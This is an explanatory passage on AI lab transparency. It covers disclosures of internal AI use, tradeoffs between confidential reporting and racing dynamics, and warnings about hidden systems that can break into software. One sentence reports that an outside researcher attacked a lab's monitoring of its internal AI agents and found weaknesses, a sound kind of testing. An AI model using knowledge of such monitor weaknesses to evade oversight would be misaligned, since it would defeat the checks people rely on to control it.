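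Labs already publish some information about their internal use of AI. Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside checks can find things that labs miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favored transparency, but they disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits.

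Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure could intensify a race between labs. If a lab announced that it had moved a large share of its chips to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. They therefore suggest publishing only broad summaries, delaying some details, and giving the sensitive ones confidentially to regulators or auditors.

Confidential reports to regulators would reduce the pressure to race, but rivals would learn too little to act as a check. Regulators would have to do that job, and they would need the expertise to understand the reports and the power to act on them. The reports would help software owners only if officials passed on the warnings.

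Labs could publish warnings about their hidden systems quickly and send regulators the figures on how many chips they use for research. A warning that a hidden system can break into common software helps the software's owners protect themselves, even if they don't know how the lab trained the system. The chip figures are much more useful to a competitor deciding how fast to go. Treating the two differently would protect more people and give competitors less reason to hurry, though even a warning would tell them that such a system is possible.
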